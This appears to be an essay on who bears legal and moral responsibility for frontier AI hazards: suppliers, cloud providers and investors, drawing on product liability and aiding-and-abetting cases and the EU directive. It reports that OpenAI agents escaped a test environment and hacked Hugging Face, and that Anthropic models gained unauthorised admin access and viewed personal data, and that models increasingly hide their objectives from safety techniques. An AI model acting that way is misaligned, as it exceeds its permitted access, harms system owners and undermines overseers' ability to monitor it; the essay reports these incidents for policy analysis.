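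By six votes to three, the Court rejected that defence. It also rejected a rule that would have required a warning whenever a maker could foresee that a buyer might add something dangerous. A maker has to warn if it meets three conditions:

- Its product requires the added part.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that the combined product is likely to be dangerous in its intended use.
- It has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger.

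The ruling applies only to maritime law, and state courts differ. In 2012, for example, the California Supreme Court sided with equipment makers in a similar asbestos case.

Ash would probably fail the first condition. Its chips need software, but a weather service can run them without a frontier model. A company that sold a household robot designed to work only with D's model would be much closer to the pump makers. Under the third condition, the duty shrinks once users understand the danger, so a developer that warns the public well may relieve other companies of the need to warn. Unlike the rule for accomplices, this one covers what a company had reason to know as well as what it actually knew.

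### Helping someone else's wrong

American courts often start from *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 decision about a burglar's partner. Linda Hamilton handled the accounts and paperwork for goods that Bernard Welch stole. She wasn't present when he killed a man during a burglary, but the court held her liable for the death. Liability required a wrongful act by Welch, Hamilton's general awareness of her role in an illegal activity, and her knowing and substantial help.

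In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court applied these ideas to much larger and more distant helpers. A gunman acting for Islamic State killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub in 2017. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google because the group used their platforms to recruit, raise money and spread propaganda. The companies allegedly knew this and did too little to stop it.

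The Court unanimously rejected the claim. Anyone could use the platforms, Islamic State got no special treatment, and the complaint didn't connect the platforms to the planning of the attack. The companies knew they played some role in the group's activities, but the Court required conscious and culpable participation in the particular wrong. It also criticised the lower court for focusing on the platforms' value to Islamic State rather than on whether the companies had culpably joined in its actions.

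Judges weigh six factors from *Halberstam* to decide whether help is substantial: the nature of the act, the amount of help, whether the helper was present, its relationship with the wrongdoer, its state of mind and how long the help lasted. Knowledge and help can partly make up for each other, so a party that gave only a little help is liable only if its state of mind was more culpable. Lepora and Goodin combine contribution with shared purpose in a similar way, but they use a formula and judges don't.

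Two years later, the Court applied similar limits to makers of goods in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. Mexico had sued seven American gun manufacturers, alleging that they aided illegal sales by dealers who supplied drug cartels. According to a FindLaw summary, an aider must take an affirmative step to further the crime and intend to make it easier. The law firm Weil (2025) writes that a merchant is not liable merely because it expects a few customers to commit crimes with what it sells.

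All nine justices ruled for the manufacturers, which sold mostly to distributors rather than directly to the dealers. Mexico hadn't identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had aided. It also complained that the manufacturers hadn't policed the dealers. The Court answered that a manufacturer doesn't become the accomplice of independent dealers by failing to make them obey the law (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025).

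A supplier can still be guilty of conspiring with its buyer. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the Court upheld a drug company's conspiracy conviction after it sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than he could lawfully have needed and encouraged the orders with discounts for large quantities. Unlike the gun manufacturers, which knew that some unknown dealers would break the law, the drug company kept encouraging one buyer whose orders made his purpose obvious.

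A cloud company that serves frontier developers is more like the drug company in one respect, because it has a few enormous customers and knows them well. But the size of the morphine orders pointed to a crime, while a huge order for computing doesn't, because training a model is usually lawful. Anyone who sued the cloud company as an aider would have to identify a wrong by the developer, such as selling a defective product or deceiving the public about test results, and show that the cloud company knew about it.

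### Cisco and surveillance built to order

The most recent Supreme Court decision on technology suppliers is *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (June 2026). Members of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, alleged that Cisco had designed a surveillance system that helped Chinese authorities find, arrest and torture them. They sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American courts for certain violations of international law. One of them also sued two executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991.

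Cisco would do badly on all four tests if the allegations set out in Justice Sotomayor's dissent in *Cisco* were true. The company allegedly competed for the contract and promised to tailor the system to the campaign against Falun Gong. Its engineers in California allegedly helped to design software that recognised members' patterns of internet use, and continued to improve it for years. In internal files, it allegedly adopted the Chinese government's descriptions of the group as "viruses" and an "evil cult". This conduct would go well beyond selling standard routers to a government that might misuse them.

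Cisco won anyway, for reasons that had little to do with its conduct. The Court held, by six votes to three, that judges may not create new rights to sue for violations of international law under the 1789 statute, because that power belongs to Congress and such suits can interfere with foreign policy. That ruled out suing the torturers under the statute, and therefore suing Cisco for helping them. The Court left in place its earlier assumption that people can sue over three offenses known in the eighteenth century: piracy, breaches of safe conduct and attacks on the rights of ambassadors. Eight justices also agreed that the 1991 act doesn't cover people who aid and abet torture.

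The decision therefore removes an important route for foreign victims to sue American technology suppliers, including those that allegedly built a harmful system to order. Some earlier suits under the statute ended in multimillion-dollar settlements, which claimants will now find much harder to get. But the Court interpreted only two federal statutes, so it didn't change the component parts doctrine or ordinary state negligence law, under which people have brought most claims over chatbots.

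The U.S. Supreme Court also did not decide whether a supplier must intend the abuse it aids or whether knowing about it is enough. Cisco raised that question in its petition, but the Court's order in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe I* (2026) accepted only the other two. The decision therefore doesn't settle whether Cisco shared the Chinese government's aim, and it doesn't establish that building such a system is morally acceptable.

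### Google and Character.AI

Among these cases, the court in *Garcia* came closest to treating a cloud provider as a maker of an AI product. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed one claim and allowed the others to continue. At this stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true, so Garcia had not yet had to prove them.

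According to the complaint, the founders developed the language model LaMDA at Google. In 2021 Google refused to release it publicly, citing its safety and fairness policies, but encouraged them to keep working on the technology. They left that November to start Character Technologies. In 2023 Google began supplying the new company with cloud computing and received a note that it could convert into shares. In August 2024, after Setzer's death, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model, and it rehired the founders.

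Judge Conway distinguished publishing an idea from supplying a part. If Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public, Google would not have supplied a component. But Garcia also alleged that the model underlying the app was "invented and initially built at Google", and that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to its development. These allegations were enough to support the claim that Google made a component.

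The judge then found that Google could have substantially participated in the integration, mainly because it supplied the cloud infrastructure. The complaint alleged that the app could not have existed without Google's chips. This finding is the weakest step in the ruling. A foundry is also indispensable to a model, but it doesn't help decide how anyone integrates the chips into a design. The seat maker in the Saturn case had taken part in design work and still won. The allegation that the model originated at Google is a much better reason to treat Google as a maker than its supply of computing.

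For the aiding claim, Garcia had to allege that Google actually knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. Under the precedents the judge cited, even recklessness about the facts would not be enough. She relied on reports in which Google's researchers discussed LaMDA's dangers, including the risk that users would read too much meaning into its words. The law professor Eric Goldman pointed out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that later evidence could defeat the inference that Google knew of the defect, such as evidence that Google believed it or Character Technologies had since dealt with the problem.

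The judge also reasoned that Google had given more help than the platforms in *Taamneh*, because its cloud services were available only to highly sophisticated customers and it had adapted them to Character Technologies' needs. Specificity therefore counted for more here than it does under the component parts doctrine. But a supplier can adapt a service innocently, and the judge gave considerable weight to how necessary the computing was, which resembles the reasoning that the Supreme Court had criticised in *Taamneh*. *Smith & Wesson*, which emphasised intent, came out 15 days after her ruling. Google might have used it on appeal, although it concerned federal criminal law and *Garcia* concerned Florida tort law.

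Google strongly disagreed with the ruling. A spokesperson told Law360 that the company "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

In January 2026, before any jury had decided who was right, the companies agreed in principle to settle several lawsuits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The agreement in Garcia's case covered Google and the founders as well as Character Technologies, and the defendants settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, Duffy reported for CNN. The terms were not immediately available. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. The 2025 order can still guide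 other judges but doesn't bind them, and it establishes only that such claims can survive an early attempt to dismiss them.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in a California state court that December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). The claims include product liability, negligence and wrongful death (MLex, *OpenAI, Microsoft face suit over woman's murder by ChatGPT-using son*, 2025).

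The complaint accuses Microsoft of approving the 2024 release of a more dangerous version of ChatGPT even though it knew OpenAI had cut safety tests short. If that is true, Microsoft had a say in the release and knew about a specific failure. Those are much stronger grounds for responsibility than investing or renting out servers. A partner that was only notified of the release would have a far better defence.

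Soelberg's own estate brought a separate suit in federal court over his death. Courthouse News reported that the defendants in that suit are also defendants in the state case. They asked the federal judge to dismiss or pause the suit because of the state case, but he refused in April 2026, citing "substantial doubt" that the state proceedings would resolve everything, according to the Daily Journal (2026). His order addressed only whether both cases should proceed, not whether OpenAI or Microsoft was responsible for either death.

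In an unrelated case, Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, accused it of betraying its charitable purpose by becoming a for-profit business, and Microsoft of aiding and abetting it. In January 2026, the judge dismissed two of the claims against Microsoft but sent the aiding claim to trial, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026). An investor and cloud provider can thus face trial for helping a developer commit an alleged wrong. But the alleged wrong in this case was the misuse of a charity, which a company could commit without creating any hazard.

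### The European directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It replaces the 1985 directive and expressly makes software a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or through the cloud. The recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, count AI systems as software and treat their developers as manufacturers. The 1985 rules presumably still cover a model released before 9 December 2026, such as Opus 5, unless its developer changes it substantially.

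An injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, not that the manufacturer was careless. The damage can be death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or the loss of certain property or data. The person can also claim from the maker of a defective component if the manufacturer of the finished product integrated it, or allowed someone else to, and the component made the product defective. A component can be a physical object, a raw material, a piece of software, or a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions.

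A component maker is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from instructions from that product's manufacturer. Ash could use this defence if its chips worked as intended and the danger came from how D trained the model. It is also unclear whether a chip used only in training is a component of the model, because no part of the chip remains in what D sells. A cloud service that runs the model for customers fits the definition of a component more easily.

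The directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. If D builds a volunteer's free program into its model and a flaw in the program injures a customer, D can be liable for the flaw, but the volunteer is not. Otherwise, the customer might have no one to claim compensation from, because nobody sold the faulty part. A company that charges for open-source software, or supplies it in exchange for personal data that it uses commercially, can still be liable.

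When several companies are liable for the same damage, each may have to pay the injured person in full and then seek repayment from the others. Like Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility, these liabilities don't have to add up to one, so D can't reduce what it owes a victim by naming more suppliers.

### Which of the four tests the law uses

None of these rules asks all four questions in the same way. The table sets out the main differences.

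| Rule | Control over design | Specificity | Knowledge | Shared aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective part | Over the part only | Not required | Foreseeable risks can count | Not required |
| Participation in integration | Central | Weak evidence of participation | Foreseeable risks can count | Not required |
| Informed buyer | Not the main question | Not required | Central, for both supplier and buyer | Not required |
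| Parts that others add | Over the original product | The product must require the part | Knew or had reason to know | Not required |
| Aiding and abetting | Can be evidence of help | A tailored service can count against the supplier | Usually actual knowledge | Conscious participation, and sometimes intent |
| EU directive | Determines some defences | Not required | Little role, apart from a defence for undiscoverable defects | Not required |

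Control matters most in the rules about making a product, which supports using control to identify creators. Shared aim matters only in the law of accomplices, so an investor that badly wants a model to exist is not a maker under product liability law unless the investor also does some of the making.

Courts give more weight to specificity, or how closely a product is tailored to its buyer, than its weak philosophical support would suggest. This is partly because judges can see a tailored contract more easily than what a supplier was thinking. But the law treats specificity inconsistently. A cloud service adapted for a customer can count as substantial help to a wrongdoer, while making a part to the buyer's specifications doesn't by itself make the supplier responsible for the design.

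### Paying after harm and warning before it

The law can hold parties liable for hazards they did not create. If a manufacturer is outside the European Union, for example, the directive lets an injured person claim from the importer, so that someone inside the EU can be made to pay. Some laws go further and place all liability on one party, as nuclear law does with the operator of a power station. These rules help victims get compensation, but they are poor evidence of who created the hazard.

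A duty of care can exist before anyone is hurt. In *Garcia*, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied a Florida rule that people who create a foreseeable risk to others, and are in a position to control it, must reduce it or ensure sufficient precautions are taken. This rule resembles part of the creator-level duty. But a person can normally sue for damages only after an injury. A frontier model might be dangerous for years before anyone has a claim, and after a large enough catastrophe, few claimants might survive or the developer might be unable to pay.

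An injured person can still lose if a warning would have changed nothing. Under the Florida cases the judge cited, someone who ignored a product's label or already knew the danger can't blame a missing warning for the injury. Garcia therefore had to allege that she would have stopped her son from using the app had she known the risks. A moral duty to disclose doesn't depend on whether the warning would change anything, since a builder should put up a warning sign at a rotten footbridge before knowing who will read it.

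The knowledge requirement in aiding cases also favors people who know less, as the walker's duty does. Google's researchers wrote down their concerns about LaMDA, and Garcia used those concerns as evidence against Google. A supplier that had never studied the danger would have been harder to sue as an aider.

Lawsuits can reveal hidden information, but late and often incompletely. Google settled, so there was no trial to examine what the company had known. Under the European directive, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has made a plausible case. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. That should help people who have already been injured, but they needed the information before they used the product. Requirements to supply information earlier, such as those in the EU's AI Act, apply even if nobody has been hurt.

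## Chip makers, cloud providers and investors

Chip makers, cloud companies and investors usually leave a model's design to its developer. This weakens the case for counting them as creators, because product liability law gives the most weight to involvement in design. But some know a good deal about the models they help build, and a few help decide when a model is safe to release. Nvidia now sells chips to frontier developers, owns shares in them and has offered to guarantee their debts.

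### Chips that anyone can buy

On 14 October 2026, a Bloomberg interviewer asked Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, whether he would stop supplying an irresponsible developer. "It's a hypothetical, but yes," he replied, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI* (2026). But he said Nvidia would talk to the customer first. He added that Nvidia doesn't run other people's companies and will go only so far in judging how they use its "general-purpose" technology. He also thought the current level of concern about AI was unwarranted.

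These qualifications are a decent defence against being called a creator. An ordinary sale of catalogue chips, like Ash's to D, scores close to zero on control, specificity and shared aim. DuPont avoided liability for the jaw implants on similar grounds.

Nvidia's chips are plainly "general-purpose" in the sense that they can do many kinds of work, but that doesn't mean Nvidia has no reason to expect one use more than another. Nvidia reported that data centres brought in $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion revenue, or about 93%, in the three months to 25 October 2026. Frontier training accounts for only part of that, since data centres are also used to answer users' questions, recommend videos and run scientific simulations. Still, Nvidia depends so heavily on the AI boom that it can't call a frontier model an unexpected use of its chips.

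Nvidia also can't easily claim ignorance of the danger. In September 2026, Huang spoke to the journalist Ezra Klein about an incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, the site for sharing models and data. Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, reported that Huang blamed poor containment and a failure to tell the software which methods were off limits. If laboratories couldn't contain their experiments, he said, "we have to shut the labs down". He also supported outside safety auditors. But Nvidia can understand such incidents without knowing what a particular unreleased model can do, and to find that out it would normally have to wait for the developer to publish its test results.

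The best case for calling Nvidia a creator is that it sells most of the world's top-end AI chips, improves them knowing that developers will train more capable models on them, and could refuse to sell. But knowledge and indispensability are not the same as design, and TSMC is arguably even harder to replace. If the argument succeeds, it must rest on Nvidia's power to refuse.

### The power to stop supplying

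Nvidia can turn buyers away. In 2025 it drew up a list of approved buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, and more than half its previous customers in the region lost their clearance, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he would cut off customers*. Such a list identifies Nvidia's customers, but the company would need quite different information to judge whether a customer's next model was safe.

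Cutting off a frontier developer would also be harder than Huang's answer suggests. The developer would keep the chips it already had, and a developer like Anthropic could do more of its training on Amazon's or Google's chips. Many developers also rent Nvidia's chips. The largest cloud and internet companies bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the same quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). To stop a developer that rented from one of them, Nvidia would need that company to cooperate, or would have to threaten its supply.

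Even a supplier that could cut off supply completely would not control a model's design. Suppose D could build a model that is good at biology and has strong safeguards, the same model with no safeguards, or one that never learns much biology. If Ash is the only chip maker, it can prevent all three by withholding chips, but if it supplies them, D chooses which model to build.

That changes if Ash attaches conditions. If Ash will sell only for the version without biology, it has made a very important design decision. If it asks only that outsiders test the model before release, this affects what people will learn about the model but doesn't directly change what the model can do. So a chip maker gains control over design only when it uses its power to shape the model.

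Ash takes on a heavier duty by insisting on a safer model. This is a real drawback, because it may seem to punish responsible suppliers and might discourage some from asking for safeguards. The extra duty should therefore cover only what Ash decided. If Ash chose the rule about biology, it should be able to explain the rule and say whether it has reason to think the rule failed, but it doesn't have to investigate the model's hacking ability.

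A chip maker that cuts off a customer also has something to disclose. Huang said that Nvidia would have a conversation first, presumably in private. If the conversation went badly and Nvidia quietly stopped deliveries, the developer could look for chips elsewhere without the public knowing. Nvidia would then have specific knowledge of a danger, which even the walker at the footbridge would have to report to someone who can act.

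Huang gave this answer in an interview, and it is not company policy. He resigned on 12 November 2026, less than a month later, and Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive, according to PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026). She may not feel bound by his answer.

### Chips designed with a developer

Some chip makers now work much more closely with their customers. In October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom announced chips that OpenAI would design and Broadcom would help develop and deploy. A month later, Nvidia and Anthropic announced that they would adapt Anthropic's models to Nvidia's chips and future Nvidia chips to Anthropic's work.

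A chip maker that partners with a developer to design a chip loses most of the defence that its product is general-purpose. It has tailored the chip to that developer's needs, its engineers have learned something about how the developer trains models, and it wants the joint project to succeed. The case for counting it as a creator of the hazards is therefore stronger on specificity, knowledge and shared aim.

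Control is harder to judge. A chip's speed and memory limit how large a model D can train at a given cost, and larger models tend to be more capable, including in dangerous ways. If Ash and D design a chip that does twice as many calculations per dollar, Ash has helped to make a more dangerous model possible. But D decides whether to use the saving to train a larger model or to train the same model for half the price. D also chooses the data, the training methods and the safeguards.

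Under their arrangement, OpenAI has more influence over the chip than Broadcom has over the model. Broadcom therefore looks like a supplier working to its buyer's specifications, and American courts don't treat such a supplier as taking part in the design of the finished product. That comparison wouldn't apply to a partnership in which chip engineers helped choose the training methods.

Hardware safeguards are the main exception. Suppose Ash builds a chip feature meant to stop thieves from copying a model out of the chip's memory, and D relies on it. Ash has then designed part of the model's safeguards, which makes it a creator in that respect, though it remains an ordinary contributor in others. It should test the feature, warn people who depend on it if it fails, and keep doing both as attackers improve.

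### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud provider has a continuing relationship with its customers, whereas a chip seller may lose track of its chips after delivery. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) examined what a cloud provider can learn about the work it hosts. They read the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them.

| Kind of information | Examples | What the provider can see |
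|---|---|---|
| The customer | Name, bank details, internet addresses | Already collected, but customers can fake much of it |
| Billing | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Already collected, and very hard to disguise |
| The whole cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Already collected, though customers could disguise some patterns, probably by slowing their work |
| Individual machines | How hard the chips and their memory are working | Collected by some providers |
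| The job itself | Code, training data, settings | Not normally visible, by design |

A cloud provider can estimate from billing records alone how much computation a customer could have done. Suppose D rents 50,000 chips for 90 days, and each can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so D could have done at most 3.9 × 10²⁶ calculations. If the chips spent 40% of their capacity on useful work, the total would be about 1.6 × 10²⁶. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶, so the provider would know from its invoices that D might have passed that threshold.

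The same calculation misses work done with other providers. Anthropic spreads its computing jobs over several suppliers, so none of them can work out the total from its own records. Heim and colleagues worry that developers might deliberately split up a job to avoid a reporting rule, as criminals do with bank deposits. They want providers to report in a standard way so that someone can add up the parts.

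A provider can also try to tell training from other work. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between machines and little traffic to the internet. Researchers have built classifiers that recognise AI jobs with 95% accuracy, but they tested them mostly on jobs they ran themselves and on a few types of hardware. Even 95% accuracy might not be enough. Suppose a provider checks 400 large jobs, of which 10 are frontier training runs, and the classifier is wrong about 5% of each kind. The provider would find nine or ten of the training runs, but would also wrongly flag about 20 other jobs.

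Training has also changed since then. Developers now do much more reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. Producing those attempts looks a lot like answering customers' questions, so the old patterns may be less reliable.

More importantly, a provider can't tell from any of this whether the model is dangerous. It normally can't see what data D used, whether D ran a particular safety test, or how the model did on it. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", which uses secure hardware to protect a job from inspection, could one day let customers prove such facts without exposing their code and data.

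### Four jobs for cloud providers

Heim and colleagues argue that cloud providers should have their own legal obligations and ethical responsibilities, in addition to those of developers. They propose four roles for cloud providers.

- As **securers**, providers would protect models and data from theft and sabotage.
- As **record keepers**, they would keep basic information about large customers and how much computing they use, which investigators could consult after an accident.
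- As **verifiers**, they would check who a customer is and whether its account of its work fits the technical data.
- As **enforcers**, they would limit or cut off service to customers who break the rules. They could also refuse to start a very large training run until the developer showed that it had notified the government.

Cloud providers already routinely keep records and close accounts. They cannot yet block a particular dangerous model while leaving the rest of the account running unless they look at the customer's code or data.

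Heim and colleagues compare these roles to the duties of banks, which check customers' identities and watch for money laundering, and of airlines, which check passengers and turn some away. Lawmakers give banks this job because banks are well placed to do it, not because banks launder money. Keeping records, verifying and enforcing could similarly be reasonable duties for a cloud company that created no hazard.

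These duties also fall well short of a creator's. The provider would mainly inform a regulator, not the people exposed to the hazard, and would check the size and type of a job more than its dangers. Under Heim and colleagues' proposal, the provider would often keep the information to itself until the authorities had legal grounds to ask for it.

In security, the cloud provider runs part of the hazardous process itself. It guards the building, controls the network and updates the hardware's basic software, while the customer manages its own staff, passwords and code. Control over design includes decisions about how to make a model safe, and protecting it from theft is an important part of that. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that the usual measures would stop most opportunists but were almost certainly inadequate against expert hackers working for a government.

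A cloud provider should therefore have a creator's duty for the security it designs. It could tell the developer and the government about a flaw at once, and tell the public that a model had been stolen or was too weakly protected for such a dangerous system. It shouldn't publish the details of a flaw that hasn't been repaired, because they would help thieves.

### Identifying customers under American law

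California nearly made some of these roles compulsory. SB 1047, a bill that the state legislature passed in 2024, mainly concerned developers but also covered companies that operate large computing clusters. Whenever a customer used enough computing to train one of the powerful models covered by the bill, the operator would have had to:

- find out who the customer was, how it was paying and what business purpose it had
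- assess whether it intended to train such a model, and check again if it kept using that much computing
- keep records of access to the cluster, and show the state's attorney general records of its compliance on request
- be able to shut down promptly the computing that the customer was using to train or run models.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but omits the bill's duties for computing clusters.

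In January 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted the government to extend such checks to domestic customers whose computing reached frontier levels. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. The identification requirements kept part of their legal basis because they also rested on an order Trump had signed in 2021. American cloud companies still appear to have no general duty to ask domestic customers what they are training, although sanctions and export controls restrict whom they can serve abroad.

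SB 1047 would have made it harder for cloud providers to benefit from ignorance. They would have had to ask about a customer's purpose, so they could not later claim that they had never considered it. They would have had to give the answers to the attorney general on request, but the public would have learned about a dangerous model only if the state chose to disclose it.

### Providers that review releases

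Microsoft has done more for OpenAI than rent it servers. In 2020, Microsoft announced a supercomputer that it had built with OpenAI for OpenAI's exclusive use. Microsoft has also described a joint safety board on which the two companies reviewed models before release. The lawsuit over Suzanne Adams's death alleges similar involvement by Microsoft in one release of ChatGPT, but no court has decided whether the allegation is true.

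Helping to design the cluster doesn't make a cloud provider a creator, for much the same reasons that helping to design a chip doesn't make a chip maker one. The work is tailored and shows that the provider wants the project to succeed, but the developer still decides what to train. Reviewing releases is much closer to creation. A provider that does this sees test results that ordinary providers don't, and if it can also require another safeguard or stop the model from reaching customers, it shares control over how the model is made safe.

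A provider with a binding vote on release could therefore pass all four tests. It has some control, has built something for this developer, knows the specific danger and has joined a plan to bring the model into use. It is fair to call it a co-creator of the released system, even if it had no say in the original training. If it learned from test results that the model could help a novice make a weapon, it could not leave the warning entirely to the developer.

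The conclusion is different if the review is only advisory. Suppose a cloud company's experts see D's results and recommend a delay, but D releases the model anyway. The company lacked control, but it now has detailed knowledge and should at least tell someone who can intervene. If the company provides most of D's computing, however, D may find its advice very hard to ignore. In that case, whether D has ever overruled the company is better evidence of its control than its formal rights are.

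Treating reviewers as creators could discourage companies from reviewing anything, which would deprive the developer of a useful check. This risk is a strong reason to match a provider's duty to what it reviewed, and perhaps to require some review so that providers can't avoid it. But the risk is a weaker reason to excuse a provider that saw a serious danger, had the power to stop the release and voted for it.

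### Shareholders, lenders and strategic investors

Money is the least specific input, since D can spend it on chips, salaries or rent. But investors differ greatly in what they know and can do.

| | Control over design | Knowledge | Shared aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive shareholder | At most a small vote | What the company publishes | May want only a return |
| Lender | Only through the terms of the loan | Enough to judge whether the borrower can repay | Wants repayment |
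| Strategic investor with a board seat or veto | Possibly substantial | May see confidential results | Often wants the technology for its own business |

Some shareholders don't help to cause the model. A buyer of newly issued shares gives money to the company, but a buyer on the stock market usually pays another investor. Buying shares in November 2026 also couldn't have helped to cause a model released that July. A purchase can contribute to later models, either directly, if the company receives the money, or slightly and indirectly, by supporting the share price, which makes it cheaper for the company to raise more money.

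Lenders can have more influence than their modest aims suggest. Anthropic disclosed that failing to meet some of its obligations could trigger defaults on others, force it to repay debt sooner and put its access to computing at risk (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). A developer in that position might feel pressure to release a profitable model early. A lender could counter this pressure by making outside safety tests a condition of the loan.

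American law on toxic waste has dealt with a similar question. In 1990, a federal appeals court suggested that a lender could be liable for cleaning up a borrower's polluted site if it was involved enough to influence how the borrower handled the waste. Banks protested, and in 1996 Congress provided that a lender could be liable as an operator only if it actually took part in managing the site, not merely because it had the power to influence the borrower. Two years later, the Supreme Court similarly held that a parent company is an operator of its subsidiary's factory if it directs the factory's handling of pollution, but not merely because it owns the subsidiary.

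These rules are about who pays to clean up land, and Congress partly wanted to keep credit available, but they suggest a sensible way to treat strategic investors. Many vetoes have nothing to do with safety. A right to block the sale of a company, for example, doesn't let an investor decide what the company's models can do, whereas a director who votes on whether to release a model shares control over it. A large stake can carry very little power. In March 2025, the *New York Times* reported from court filings that Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights, board seats or board observers. Google has since promised far more money, possibly on different terms.

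### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 is unusually good evidence of what investors know. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages set out risks to the business, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused or weaponized it, or if it copied itself or acted with great autonomy.

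Several of the warnings concern Anthropic's ability to understand its own models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the models do a growing share of the company's coding and research, including safety research. A misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into its successors. The models have also become better at evading some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so Anthropic may become less able to measure how well aligned they are.

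Some of the disclosures describe past events. Mills reported that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. In one case, a model found a password and used it to gain administrator access, then changed settings and looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

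Anthropic also acknowledged that its commercial success depends on having the best models, and that their abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. A month earlier, The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reported that the company didn't know what return its spending on safety would bring. New shareholders might therefore want it to spend less on safety.

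Companies publish such warnings to protect investors. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Research told Ortutay that the rules help people decide whether to risk "their hard-earned money". A fact is generally important enough to disclose if a reasonable investor would care about it. Companies therefore tend to present dangers to the public as dangers to themselves. Anthropic, for example, writes of reputational damage, new regulation and harm to its business.

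In a passage of its prospectus that Nolan quoted, Anthropic said that an AI catastrophe could be too large for any insurer, and perhaps for the whole insurance industry. The company might then have to bear the loss itself, which matters to shareholders, but there might also be no money to compensate someone living near the site of a biological attack. She has more to lose than a shareholder and can't reduce her risk by selling shares, yet the prospectus was written for investors.

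The public can also read the document, and its account of the four models is useful to anyone. But a prospectus isn't creator-level disclosure, because it isn't directed to the people exposed and doesn't include advice on what they should do. It might also omit a hazard that threatened many people but was unlikely to cost the company money. Anthropic has to provide the missing disclosure in its other publications, such as its system cards.

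### What an informed shareholder owes

Someone who buys Anthropic's shares after reading the risk factors knows that the danger is serious and that the company is unsure how well it can measure it. She therefore meets a general version of the knowledge test, but she has no secret to disclose, because the public can learn the same things. A fund manager who heard about a hidden test result in a private meeting would have one.

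Whether the shareholder is complicit is a separate question, which arises only if the developer does something wrong. Suppose it conceals a dangerous result and she keeps her shares after finding out. Kutz would mainly ask whether she has joined the developer's project. Lepora and Goodin would also consider the size of her contribution. If she put $6,000 into an offering that raised $60 billion, she supplied one ten-millionth of the money.

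The shared-aim test gives a conscientious investor a higher score than a speculator. Anthropic presents its share offering as a step towards reducing the risks of AI. An investor who believes this, and buys shares so that a careful developer can stay at the frontier, fully intends that its models be built, while a speculator does not. The result is less odd than it seems, because sharing an aim makes someone answerable for a project without making the project bad. The believer should be readier than the speculator to explain why she supported it, and more troubled if it goes wrong. Neither is a creator, because they didn't design anything.

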